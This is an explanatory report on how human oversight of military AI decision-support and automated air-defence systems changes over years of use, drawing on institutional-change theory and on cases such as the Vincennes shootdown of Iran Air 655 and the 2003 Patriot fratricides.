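# How human oversight of military AI decision support changes over years of use

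## What does it mean for people to oversee military AI decision support?

Armed forces have begun to use machine-learning software to search for targets, rank them and suggest how to strike them, while a person formally decides whether to use force. Specialists call such software an AI decision-support system, or AI-DSS. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System (MSS), a targeting and command program from Palantir. Israel's Gospel and Lavender and Ukraine's Delta have related uses. Human oversight means the arrangements by which people check, approve, correct and answer for what these systems recommend. It includes much more than the work of the officer using the system, and it can change over the years even if the rule that a human decides stays the same.

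### Decision support, old and new

An AI-DSS analyses data, nominates targets or recommends courses of action, but does not itself release a weapon. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces military decision-support systems back to the 1970s and notes that the early ones relied on intricate decision trees that specialists wrote by hand. A rule-based program of this kind always gives the same output for the same input. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. An officer who doubts the answer can check it by redoing the calculation.

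In machine learning, developers train a model on large volumes of data, and the model's behaviour comes from statistical patterns that nobody wrote down. This lets the model pick out a vehicle in drone video or a suspicious habit in phone records. It also often makes the path from input to output hard to follow, so the officer can no longer check the output by repeating the calculation.

Nadibaidze and colleagues sort AI-DSS by whether they describe what is there, predict what may happen, or prescribe what to do. Many systems do all three. The definition in *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) also includes automating the steps that carry out a decision. For instance, once a human has approved a strike, MSS automatically sends the target information and the order to fire to the right artillery units.

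An autonomous weapon differs from decision support because, once someone has activated it, it selects targets and applies force without further human intervention. The distinction is less firm in practice, since the same machine can fall into either category depending on a setting. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile. In its manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage the target the system has selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages by itself. Policy has mostly kept the distinction. The main US rule on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not extend to AI-DSS.

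### One target, from aim to aftermath

Armies repeat a procedure called the targeting cycle, in which they set aims, find and validate targets, choose means, strike and assess the result. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published versions into four phases. The American version has six. A student guide from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff places the commander's decision in phase 4, after target development and the analysis of available weapons. The phases overlap, and staffs often go back a step.

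Suppose rockets are hitting a port, and the crews may be hiding their launchers in a warehouse on the edge of an inland town. The commander first sets the aims, which are to stop the rocket fire and keep the town's water and power running. Software has little part in this so far. Blanchard and Bruun think that AI support for setting such high-level aims is probably more aspiration than fact, though wargames that use AI may influence those aims indirectly.

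The system then searches by combining satellite images, drone video and intercepted calls. A vision model marks several shapes beside the warehouse as launcher trucks, and the program lists the warehouse third out of forty candidates, with a confidence score of 0.8. An analyst reads the entry and nominates the warehouse, which only proposes it as a target. What counts as a possible target depends on whose doctrine applies. Under the 2021 edition of *AJP-3.9*, NATO's targeting doctrine, a target may be any area, structure, object, person or group against which a capability can create an effect, including an effect on attitudes. The United States entered a reservation in favour of a narrower definition, under which a target is an entity or object that performs a function for the threat.

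The next step is validation, in which people confirm that the proposed target matches its description and that their forces may lawfully strike it. The Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology* gives the order as nomination, vetting, validation, listing and prioritisation. Vetting is the American name for checking the underlying intelligence, which validation in the broad sense includes. At this stage a person has to ask whether the trucks might be crane lorries, how old the images are, and who else uses the building. Software can search the no-strike list, a register of protected entities, in a moment, but a person still has to interpret the result. Germany pointed out in a reservation to NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), an edition since replaced, that policy alone may put an entity on the list, so not every attack on a listed entity breaks the law. The score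 of 0.8 is at best an estimate of how likely the shapes are to be launcher trucks, and it doesn't show whether a merchant still stores grain in the other half of the warehouse.

The staff now choose a weapon. The system can pair aircraft with munitions and estimate the damage to a nearby block of flats. International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. A program can estimate how many people would die, but no formula determines whether the harm is excessive, so the commander has to judge that, normally with a legal adviser's help.

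The trucks then start their engines. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, includes a similar development in its worked example. The analyst asks the system for new options that use only the forces already on station, and the available munition has a larger blast radius. The system updates its damage estimate within moments. The commander and the lawyer must then weigh the chance of losing the target against a greater risk to civilians, and they may have only minutes to do so, using figures nobody has had time to check.

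If the commander approves, software may send the order, but someone still has to watch the target and call off the strike if a bus pulls up. The system then compares images from before and after the strike, and people decide whether the launchers were really there, whether civilians died, and whether an investigation is needed.

### Four levels of oversight

The operator who reviews an output is closest to the system. A false identification by an AI-DSS does harm only when a human accepts it and acts on it, so Blanchard and Bruun argue that safeguards have to centre on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard what they see. For the warehouse, that means an analyst with the time, the raw images and the authority to remove an entry from the list.

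The commander and the legal adviser who approve a strike work mostly from what the analysts have passed on and may never see the original video. They consider the strike's purpose, its legality and how much harm is acceptable. In a large headquarters, they share this work with others. For example, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the US joint targeting manual, provides for a joint targeting coordination board and assigns separate duties to staffs and component commands.

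Much oversight happens before there is a target. The organisation buys and tests the software, trains its users and writes the doctrine that makes some checks compulsory. For example, the US Air Force's *AFI14-417* (2026) assigns responsibility for target development and collateral damage estimates at unit level, and the US Joint Targeting School's syllabus (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2026) includes a lesson on telling lawful from unlawful targets. This early oversight also includes legal review of new equipment. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges states parties to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Blanchard and Bruun find it unclear how far this obligation covers AI-DSS. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has argued that it covers systems that influence how forces use their weapons, but states have not yet addressed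 the question systematically.

Legislatures, courts and inspectors oversee from outside the military. They can demand tests, withhold money, hear cases and investigate. A legislature can also work through the military itself, as the US Congress did when it provided, in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, for a team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Outsiders depend heavily on what the military records and releases, and sometimes they don't even have the rules. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*, reported on a 230-page Pentagon manual of target development standards that had only just come to light. It contains a warning that poor diligence can have "negative strategic repercussions".

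A weakness at one level can go unnoticed at the others. If the Air Force in the invented case had tested its vision model only on desert imagery, the analyst could not tell from the screen that the model does badly in a green river valley, and the commander would be even less likely to notice.

### In the loop and on the loop

Debates about military AI distinguish between a person *in the loop*, who must start or approve each action, and a person *on the loop*, who monitors actions the system starts and can intervene. A Patriot crew is in the loop in manual mode and on the loop when it supervises auto-fire with the power to stop it. Nearly every official description of an AI-DSS puts a human in the loop.

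The labels describe where a person sits in a procedure, but not how much time and information the person has or what happens to someone who says no. An analyst who spends an hour on the warehouse and finds the grain merchant is in the loop, and so is one who clears it in twenty seconds because thirty-nine other entries are waiting. Nadibaidze and colleagues conclude that having a human in or on the loop doesn't guarantee any particular quality of involvement. They add that it is misleading to picture one person facing one machine. Targeting runs through several systems and many people, each working on the output of the last.

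Blanchard and Bruun go further, arguing that speed and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs, could together reduce an operator to passive approval. The AI-DSS would then be, in effect, an autonomous weapon. In their account, this depends on the surroundings in which a force uses the system, its technical connections (above all to weapons), and the organisation's rules about who may authorise what. Their argument describes mechanisms and uses examples from press reports. It establishes that a human in the loop can be a formality, but not how often this happens.

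### Four points of comparison

Because the labels carry so little information, comparing two armies, or the same army ten years apart, requires more concrete questions. Four such questions apply to any case and period.

| Question | Answer for the invented warehouse |
|---|---|
| What does the system do? | It detects possible launcher trucks, ranks the building, proposes weapons, estimates damage and sends the order after approval. |
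| Who must approve? | The commander with authority for a strike of that expected harm, after legal advice. |
| What checks come before approval? | A second source of intelligence, the no-strike list, a damage estimate and a legal review, with the last two repeated if the weapon changes. |
| Who answers for an error? | The commander for the decision, analysts and advisers for their own work, and the state for investigating and for any breach of law. |

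Three years later, the same headquarters might use the system for the same tasks and still require the same commander's signature. But the unit might have come to treat two feeds inside the program as its "second source", and the lawyer might now review strikes in batches. Only the third answer would have changed, and an outsider who just asked whether a human still approves would not notice. The fourth answer is fragile for another reason. Blanchard and Bruun note that legal responsibility stays with humans and states and cannot pass to a machine, yet an opaque model and a long line of contributors, from the developer to the duty officer, can make it hard to tell why the system made a recommendation.

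### Does "support" preserve judgment?

Defenders of AI-DSS argue that people still make the final decision. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", wrote Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, in March 2026. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, as director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, called MSS a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker". Nadibaidze examines this description critically in *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making*. An article in JUSTICE, a journal of Jewish lawyers and jurists, defends Israel's use of AI on procedural grounds, saying that its forces use AI only for early intelligence work and that people corroborate the results and review them legally before any attack.

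Another claim is that AI decision support improves judgment. Human staffs without AI make terrible mistakes, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the 2015 US strike on a hospital in Kunduz. They describe planners who keep target lists in spreadsheets and slides that fall out of sync between headquarters, causing errors that can kill civilians or friendly troops. A single shared, current picture would remove this source of error and free people from clerical work to think about the decision. This is plausible, but the tools they propose for air planning do not yet exist, so the benefit there is a forecast.

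Critics reply that an AI-DSS settles much of the decision before the human is involved. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that it determines which candidates appear, in what order and with which options attached. A commander who carefully considers one target may never learn which others the system left off the list. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, likewise dispute the assumption that such tools augment human decisions without influencing them. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) applies the objection to the law, where relying on computed estimates may crowd out the contextual judgment needed to decide whether civilian harm is "excessive". Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, goes furthest, opposing any reliance on AI-DSS for identifying, selecting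 and engaging targets.

The critics' argument is weaker than it may seem, because other people have always shaped the decisions that reach commanders. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform about 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. An AI-DSS adds scale, speed and opacity. A commander can ask an analyst why the warehouse came third, but may not get a useful explanation from a model. Defenders rely heavily on the final signature, which can follow an hour of careful review or only twenty seconds.

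Some of the disagreement also comes from treating very different software as one thing. Wood and colleagues urge writers to name the system they mean, since an objection to a program that nominates people from phone data may not apply to one that counts tanks in a photograph. For any particular system, the disagreement depends on how often reviewers reject or amend a recommendation, how long they take, whether they consult anything outside the program, and whether those habits persist through years of routine use.

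## How can oversight change without anyone deciding to change it?

Scholars use "institutions" to mean lasting rules and procedures that structure what people do. They long explained institutional change by upheavals, such as a war, a crisis or a new government, that replaced one arrangement with another. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, Mahoney and Thelen argue that this misses changes too slow to show up in the few years a typical study covers. Their opening example is Britain's House of Lords. Governments cut its powers in 1911, added life peers in 1958 and sharply reduced the number of hereditary peers in 1999. No single reform abolished the old aristocratic chamber, but by 2006 it had become a significant defender of civil liberties.

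Slow change is possible because somebody has to apply every rule, usually somebody who didn't write it. Mahoney and Thelen add that no rule is precise enough for every situation, that its writers cannot foresee all the conditions of its use, and that it rests on unwritten assumptions. In the warehouse case, whoever is on shift has to decide whether two feeds inside one program count as a second source, but probably thinks of this as clearing a backlog. Mahoney and Thelen allow for such unintended change, which they say can be a by-product of disputes in which no party wanted the result.

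### Four kinds of slow change

Streeck and Thelen (2005), in *Beyond Continuity*, a volume on advanced political economies, sorted gradual changes into types. Mahoney and Thelen take up four of these types and argue that which one is favoured depends on whether defenders of the existing rule can block changes to it and on how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing it.

Layering means adding new rules beside old ones that stay in force. It is most likely when the old rule has strong defenders and leaves little discretion, so reformers can neither repeal it nor bend it. For example, European conservatives who could not dismantle public pensions added voluntary schemes alongside them and hoped the balance would shift toward the new schemes. Suppose two analysts in a targeting cell, the group of staff who prepare strikes, must review every nomination, and the lawyers insist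 on keeping that rule. The headquarters adds a fast lane for vehicles that the system scores above 0.95, where one analyst reviews each nomination within ten minutes. Two years later, the two-analyst rule is still in the manual, but four in five nominations go through the fast lane.

Policy drift occurs when a rule stays the same while circumstances change its effect, and the people who could update it don't. Suppose one lawyer must review each nomination. If the cell produces five in an eight-hour shift, the lawyer has 96 minutes for each. If new software raises the number to eighty, the lawyer has six minutes. Mahoney and Thelen expect drift where vetoes are strong and discretion is wide. People with a veto can use it to stop a repeal, but not to get more lawyers hired. Drift can also be deliberate. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party kept its dominance partly by declining to move parliamentary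 seats to the growing cities. Similarly, a commander who never asks for a second lawyer may know that reviews will get shorter.

In conversion, people put an existing rule or body to a new purpose. Conversion requires ambiguous wording and weak opposition. In 1982, a French Socialist government passed laws to strengthen trade unions, but employers used ambiguities in the laws to set up company-level bodies that competed with the unions. A targeting cell might set up a weekly panel to catch false identifications, with a charter to "improve the quality of nominations". A new chairman under pressure for more targets could keep the members and the charter but use the meetings to ask analysts why they had rejected the system's recommendations.

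Displacement, the removal and replacement of old rules, is the type of change that outsiders notice most easily, since it can happen in a day. It is most likely where the old rule's defenders are weak and the rule leaves no room for reinterpretation. It can also be slow, when people gradually switch to a new arrangement that competes with the old one. Suppose a cell keeps its paper target folders while it tries out a digital workflow. The commander reads only the screen, so the analysts stop filling in the folders, including the page on which they had to write down their doubts. A year later, when nobody is using the folders, an order abolishes them.

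Mahoney and Thelen developed this scheme for legislatures, welfare systems and property law, so applying it to a military headquarters takes some care. They note that an actor with a strong veto over one institution may have none over another. A commander can usually rewrite local procedure but cannot change the law of war or a national directive. If the theory holds for armed forces, high-level rules should mostly stay in place while new rules are added around them and changing circumstances alter their effect. Conversion and displacement should be more common in local procedures. An observer who reads only the national directive would then miss most of the change.

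None of these theories, nor any of those below, implies that oversight must weaken. Mahoney and Thelen say that room for interpretation allows change in both directions, citing Robert Lieberman's work on the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Congress made the commission weak in 1964, more or less on purpose. Its officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and the courts read the law so broadly that a weak rule became one of the world's strongest affirmative action regimes. A military lawyer could similarly strengthen oversight by reading "adequate imagery" to mean the raw video, and by refusing to sign without it until the analysts routinely attach it.

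### Practical drift and the 1994 shootdown

The four types concern rules, but Snook, a US Army lieutenant colonel with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, was interested in what people actually do. He called his explanation practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". In policy drift, circumstances change while people may still follow the rule exactly, whereas in practical drift people stop doing what the rule requires, usually because something else works better locally.

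His case was an accident over northern Iraq, where the United States and its allies had closed the airspace to Iraqi aircraft after the 1991 Gulf War to protect the Kurds. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters there, killing all 26 people aboard. An AWACS, an aircraft that carries a large radar and a team of controllers, was controlling both flights. The fighter pilots twice told the controllers that they had unknown radar contacts, but nobody replied that friendly helicopters were in the area.

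Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, reconstruct how such a change could happen. One AWACS controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone and was supposed to hand them over to a second controller when they entered it. Crews skipped this handover for helicopters. The Black Hawks normally stayed just inside the border, and two handovers for such a short visit probably seemed a waste of effort. The shortcut looked safe until the helicopters flew deep into the zone. The second controller did not know they were there, and the first thought they were still near the edge.

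The same accident also includes examples of slow change in the rules themselves. A standing order barred all aircraft from the zone until fighters had swept it. The helicopters had an official exception, which is an example of layering, but nobody had told the fighter pilots about it. The operation's mission changed in September 1991, and a reorganisation removed the post that linked the Army's helicopters to the air staff, but nobody revised the operations plan. This comes close to policy drift, because the plan's wording stayed the same while the organisation it described disappeared.

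Local practice could also be safer than the written procedure, and one squadron's extra care helped to hide a gap in another. The head of an F-16 squadron made a special effort to get the helicopters' flight schedules because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet the helicopters. The leader of the F-15 squadron did not get them. The operation's commander flew with the F-16s and saw the schedules at their briefings, so he assumed that every squadron had them.

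The case is imperfect evidence of practical drift. Leveson and colleagues found that nobody had ever written a procedure for handing over helicopters, so the crews had in part adapted a rule for other aircraft rather than abandoned one of their own. They also dispute Snook's claim that the handover was missed because a broken computer terminal had separated the two controllers, since crews normally skipped the step even when the two sat side by side. Drift does not explain everything, either. The lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters, and his wingman did not say that he could not identify them. The pilots had trained on photographs taken from the ground, of Black Hawks without the extra fuel tanks these ones carried. Official investigators counted more than 130 mistakes. Selection bias is also a problem, because people study shortcuts closely after a disaster but seldom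 when the shortcuts have done no harm.

### When the exception becomes the standard

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. The design did not allow for such damage, but the shuttles returned safely, and after each review the engineers treated a little more of it as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Unlike the AWACS crews, who had stopped making a handover, the engineers had seen the problem, measured it, discussed it and signed it off, largely within their own procedures.

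Anyone looking for evidence is more likely to find normalisation in the minutes than practical drift, which tends to go unrecorded. For example, a targeting cell's monthly review might note that the system mistook farm lorries for launchers in 2 per cent of cases and ask for a fix. If a review two years later describes a rate of 6 per cent as "within the expected range", the cell has normalised the error and recorded the change in its own reviews.

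*Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) applies a similar idea to states. It distinguishes legal norms, from treaties to voluntary declarations, from social norms, which are shared and often unwritten understandings of what is appropriate. On paper, states largely agree that humans must control the use of force, and language to that effect appears in UN talks on autonomous weapons and a 2023 US political declaration. These texts don't specify how much control is enough. Bode argues that states have been answering that question in practice since the 1960s, beginning with air defences that give their operators seconds to react. As states repeatedly design and use such systems, the standard shifts before anyone amends a text.

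The inference from practice to norm is open to challenge. When armed forces buy a system with a very short reaction time, they show that they will tolerate it, but not necessarily that they think it is right. An official who defended a six-second review on the ground that everyone works that way would be better evidence of a norm. One of Bode's own examples also suggests that the explicit norm still has some force. The Turkish company STM had advertised its Kargu-2, a drone that hovers and then dives into its target, as having "both autonomous and manual modes". A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it to attack people without human supervision. STM replied that an operator carries out every mission. The company evidently saw a reason to describe the drone as under human control, whatever it can do.

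### How the software changes the headquarters

Besides adding pressure through more nominations and less time, the software also changes the organisation that adopts it, Lindsay (2023) argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. Commercial AI works well, he says, because it operates in orderly conditions, with plentiful data, frequent chances to train and enforceable law. War offers little of this, so armed forces that want AI to work are likely to create some of that order themselves through more formal processes, and to use AI mostly where conditions are already regular.

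Lindsay borrows a distinction from economics. A substitute does an existing job more cheaply or better, and a complement becomes more valuable because of it. Cars replaced horses, but they also made roads, repair shops and petrol stations more valuable. Debate about military AI focuses on machines replacing people, and Lindsay thinks the complements deserve at least as much attention. In a targeting cell, they would include people who label images, reconcile place names and keep the no-strike database current. These jobs look clerical, but whoever decides which vehicles count as "launchers" influences every later strike on one without appearing in the chain of approval.

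Oversight could improve or worsen as a result. Standard forms and databases give an investigator more to examine than a telephone call between two officers would. But Lindsay worries about administrative complexity that nobody can manage, and he observes that over half a century armed forces have become both more dependent on information systems and more troubled by coordination problems. His article is a theoretical argument, so it offers a reason to expect headquarters to reorganise around their software but no estimate of how quickly or extensively they will do so.

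### The case for leaders and shocks

An older literature holds that armed forces hardly ever change gradually. *Evolving towards military innovation* (2023), a study of the Australian Army, summarises this literature and disagrees with it. Barry Posen argued that military reform often depends on maverick officers with political protection from outside the military. Stephen Rosen emphasised senior leaders within the services who build coalitions and control promotions. Both expect long periods of stability followed by sudden change. On this view, if a headquarters checks its targets less carefully than it used to, the likely cause is an order, a new commander or a war.

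The aftermath of the 1994 shootdown supports the role of shocks, because it brought fixes for gaps that years of small adjustments had left open. Helicopter pilots later testified that they had complained six months before the shootdown about fighters locking radar onto them, and that they had urgently needed to be able to talk to the fighters. New radios arrived only after the accident. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review for Congress by its audit office, reports that within 24 hours commanders had modified the rules of engagement, put helicopter flight times into the daily tasking order and defined the duties of AWACS crews more closely. Hundreds of other corrections came later.

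Orders from above change oversight less reliably. GAO found that about a week before the shootdown, the air component's director of operations had reminded fighter pilots to report to the command officer aboard the AWACS, after F-15 pilots had at first ignored an instruction to break off an intercept. On the day of the shootdown, the pilots still did not report the unidentified helicopters to the command officer. *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare* (Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo, 2023) describes General Gordon Sullivan's campaign to digitise the US Army in the 1990s. Sullivan had the rank and vision that leader-centred theories call for, but the change still took another generation.

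The Australian study drew on interviews with 17 serving officers and one defence civil servant about AI in command and control. It found attitudes rooted in the Army's earlier digitisation programmes and an emerging consensus about where to go next. This change was slow, but officers debated it openly and intended it. A case therefore needs separate evidence on whether oversight changed gradually and whether anyone decided to change it. The interviews record what officers in one army thought about future systems, which may not match what they do once they have them.

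The sequence of events is often the best clue. If leaders decided on the change, their order comes before the new practice. If practice drifted, it changed first, and the written rules were updated late or never. This test can mislead, because a secret order looks like drift from outside. The explanations can also combine, as when a war raises the number of nominations tenfold overnight (a shock) while the rule about one lawyer stays the same (policy drift). The table's right-hand column matters most, since nearly any change can be made to fit one of these labels after the fact.

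| Explanation | What one would observe | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Layering | Exceptions, fast lanes or extra audits appear beside an old rule that stays in force, and cover a growing share of cases | The additions cover few cases, or a new rule has replaced the old one |
| Policy drift | The text stays the same while workload or technology changes, and nobody updates it | Leaders adjust staffing or limits as conditions change |
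| Conversion | The same rule or body serves a new purpose, and people cite the old wording to justify it | Its use still matches its founding purpose |
| Displacement | Staff abandon an old procedure, or leaders repeal it, and another takes its place | Staff still follow the old procedure |
| Practical drift (Snook) | Units depart from written procedure in small, convenient steps that differ from unit to unit and leave little record | Practice matches procedure, or an order authorised the departure |
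| Normalisation of deviance (Vaughan) | Logs or minutes record known errors, and reviewers accept larger ones over time | The same error brings the same response year after year |
| Mutual reshaping of software and organisation (Lindsay) | New posts, data standards and formal procedures follow the software | The software replaces some staff and the rest of the headquarters carries on as before |
| Practice-based norms (Bode) | Several armed forces settle into similar use, and officials later cite that use as sufficient control | Officials treat the usage as a breach, or agree a definition first and change practice to fit |
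| Decision by leaders | A dated order, budget or appointment comes before the change in practice | Practice changed well before the order |
| Shock | Many units change abruptly soon after a war, attack or accident | The change was under way before the event and kept its pace |

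## What did earlier automated air defences show over decades of use?

Armed forces have supervised automated air defences for far longer than they have used AI-DSS. These older systems sort radar tracks by speed, height and path, using written rules rather than machine learning. Public records on Aegis, used on American warships, and Patriot, used on land, are unusually full, largely because official inquiries followed when their crews shot down aircraft by mistake.

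### Aegis and Iran Air Flight 655

Aegis links a ship's radar to computers that track many aircraft at once and guide missiles to them. Crews can run it at several levels of automation. In manual operation, people start each step of an engagement. At intermediate settings, the computer does more of the preparation and a person authorises the shot. At the most automatic setting, meant for fast or massed attacks, the system fires at any track that meets criteria the crew entered beforehand, unless someone stops it. The captain's main act of control may then be choosing those criteria, hours before the shot.

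On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled trip from Bandar Abbas to Dubai with some 290 people on board. The crew, not the computer, decided to fire. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reports that a missile supervisor asked for spoken confirmation of the order and pressed the button that authorised firing, and Captain Will Rogers turned the key.

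The airliner had taken off late, from an airport that Iranian fighters also used. A sailor looked for the flight in the published timetable but missed it, which the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes partly to the delay, the dark control room and the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai. The operator in charge of identification then read a military transponder code that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had left his interrogator aimed at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away, so the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's main computer held only a civilian code for the flight, but the crew labelled the track "F-14" on the large screen that the senior officers shared. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge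 him.

In the last 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, a petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending, when it was actually climbing through about 12,000 feet. Rogers's air-warfare adviser passed on the report without checking the readout in front of him, which showed the climb. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told the investigators. The large screen could not display altitude. Medical officers who advised the inquiry thought that the petty officer, under stress, had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". One crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The ship's tapes show that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as the airliner fell. The ship's written report, sent more than nine hours later, still described a descending F-14.

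Before Flight 655 was shot down, people attached a wrong label to its track, and their colleagues then treated the label as a fact. The investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer alone, so the case is not a clear example of excessive trust in machines.

For the Gulf deployment, Rogers had also moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him, and an inexperienced officer took over the post that coordinated the operators' reports. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought this removed a double check on those reports, though he accepted that earlier drills had given Rogers no reason to expect this effect.

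Senior officers disagreed about who should be held responsible for the errors. Crist issued the adviser a letter of censure for failing to verify what he told the captain. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw mistakes but no culpable conduct, and the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, ordered the letter withdrawn. Crist also thought the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal", while Crowe doubted that it was decisive.

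Within weeks the regional command revised the radio warning that ships gave to unknown aircraft. The investigators advised against changing the rules of engagement. They asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screen, making the interrogator follow the selected aircraft, and training crews among simulated airliners. Carlucci approved the recommendations with the commanders' amendments and sent them to the Navy. His approval is good evidence of what the Pentagon thought had gone wrong, but weak evidence of what crews were doing five years later.

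### Patriot before and after 2003

The fullest account of Patriot's long-term use is *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who began working on the system in the late 1970s. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, with the operator in the loop, and an automatic mode, with the operator on the loop. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a short-lived defence against nuclear missiles that was meant to operate at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower and more crowded airspace, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance telling crews not to use the automatic mode.

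Crews switched to automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a person to handle each step. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none were shot down, and he says the Army left the war "very full of itself". It kept using the automatic mode while staffing crews with less experienced people and shortening their training. Hawley had warned about the problem in a 1992 paper, but the warning had no effect. The Army adopted the new way of working openly, after a war that seemed to vindicate it, so this was not quite practical drift.

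The consequences came during the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, when a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules let crews defend themselves against such missiles, so the crew acted within its authority. In a separate incident, a US fighter pilot fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy missile site. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reported that the battery had mistakenly tracked the fighter.

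The other fatal case was the loss of a US Navy F-18. After the Tornado was destroyed, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that people could check again before anything fired, but the batteries stayed in automatic mode. When radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile's seeker, searching for the false target, found the F-18 instead. The two shootdowns killed three airmen.

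The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas, and none did any damage. The board was much more critical of Patriot's performance around friendly aircraft. The transponder system for telling friend from foe performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and batteries received little information from other radars. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

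A ratio like that makes even a rare error serious. Suppose the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over the campaign's 41,000 flights, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. Nearly a third of its alarms would be false, even though it had classified 99.99 per cent of friendly flights correctly. A crew that had seen only the 99.99 per cent figure would have good reason to trust the system in general, but would be wrong to trust any single alarm on that basis.

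An Army board recommended reprimanding the battalion officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army taught them. After the F-18's loss, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own approval for each shot. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

The Army also accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight to the chain of decisions, and taught crews to question how the software had classified a track. But Hawley found that courses had not become much longer, and that the Army still rotated soldiers to new posts before they had mastered the job. The Army had not adopted the new approaches to training that specialists recommended. When tests of software upgrades departed from the script, crews still made errors like those of 2003.

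Hawley took part in the dispute he describes, and events bore out his warning, so his judgment of the Army is not neutral. The Defense Science Board independently supports him on automatic operation and training before 2003. The evidence for the later lapses is mainly his own observation.

| Question | Patriot as fielded, 1984 | Start of the 2003 invasion | After the F-18's loss, to 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
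| What does the system do? | Tracks and classifies aircraft and prepares a shot | Also fires by itself in automatic mode | Has the same basic functions |
| Who must approve? | The operator, under guidance against automatic mode | Nobody in automatic mode, though the operator can stop a shot | The Air Force's controlling authority |
| What checks come before approval? | The operator's own assessment of the track | Few, by crews whose training taught them to trust the software | Extra oversight, and crews who know how to query a classification |
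| Who answers for an error? | No accident put this to the test | A board recommended a reprimand for one battalion officer | Crews fired no more Patriots in that war, so no case arose |

### Did decades of practice lower the standard?

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that the standard for what counts as human control has long been falling. They catalogued automated features in 28 air defence systems and examined four sets of failures, including Flight 655, the Patriot shootdowns, and the destruction of airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. At least 89 militaries use air defences of this general kind. Bode and Watts argue that as designers automated more of the work, operators went from controlling a system to supervising it, and ended up with a role that is both minimal and impossibly complex. Accidents led armed forces to adjust their tactics but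 not to ask whether they should keep adding automation. Bode and Watts conclude that an unwritten norm has emerged under which a smaller human role counts as appropriate.

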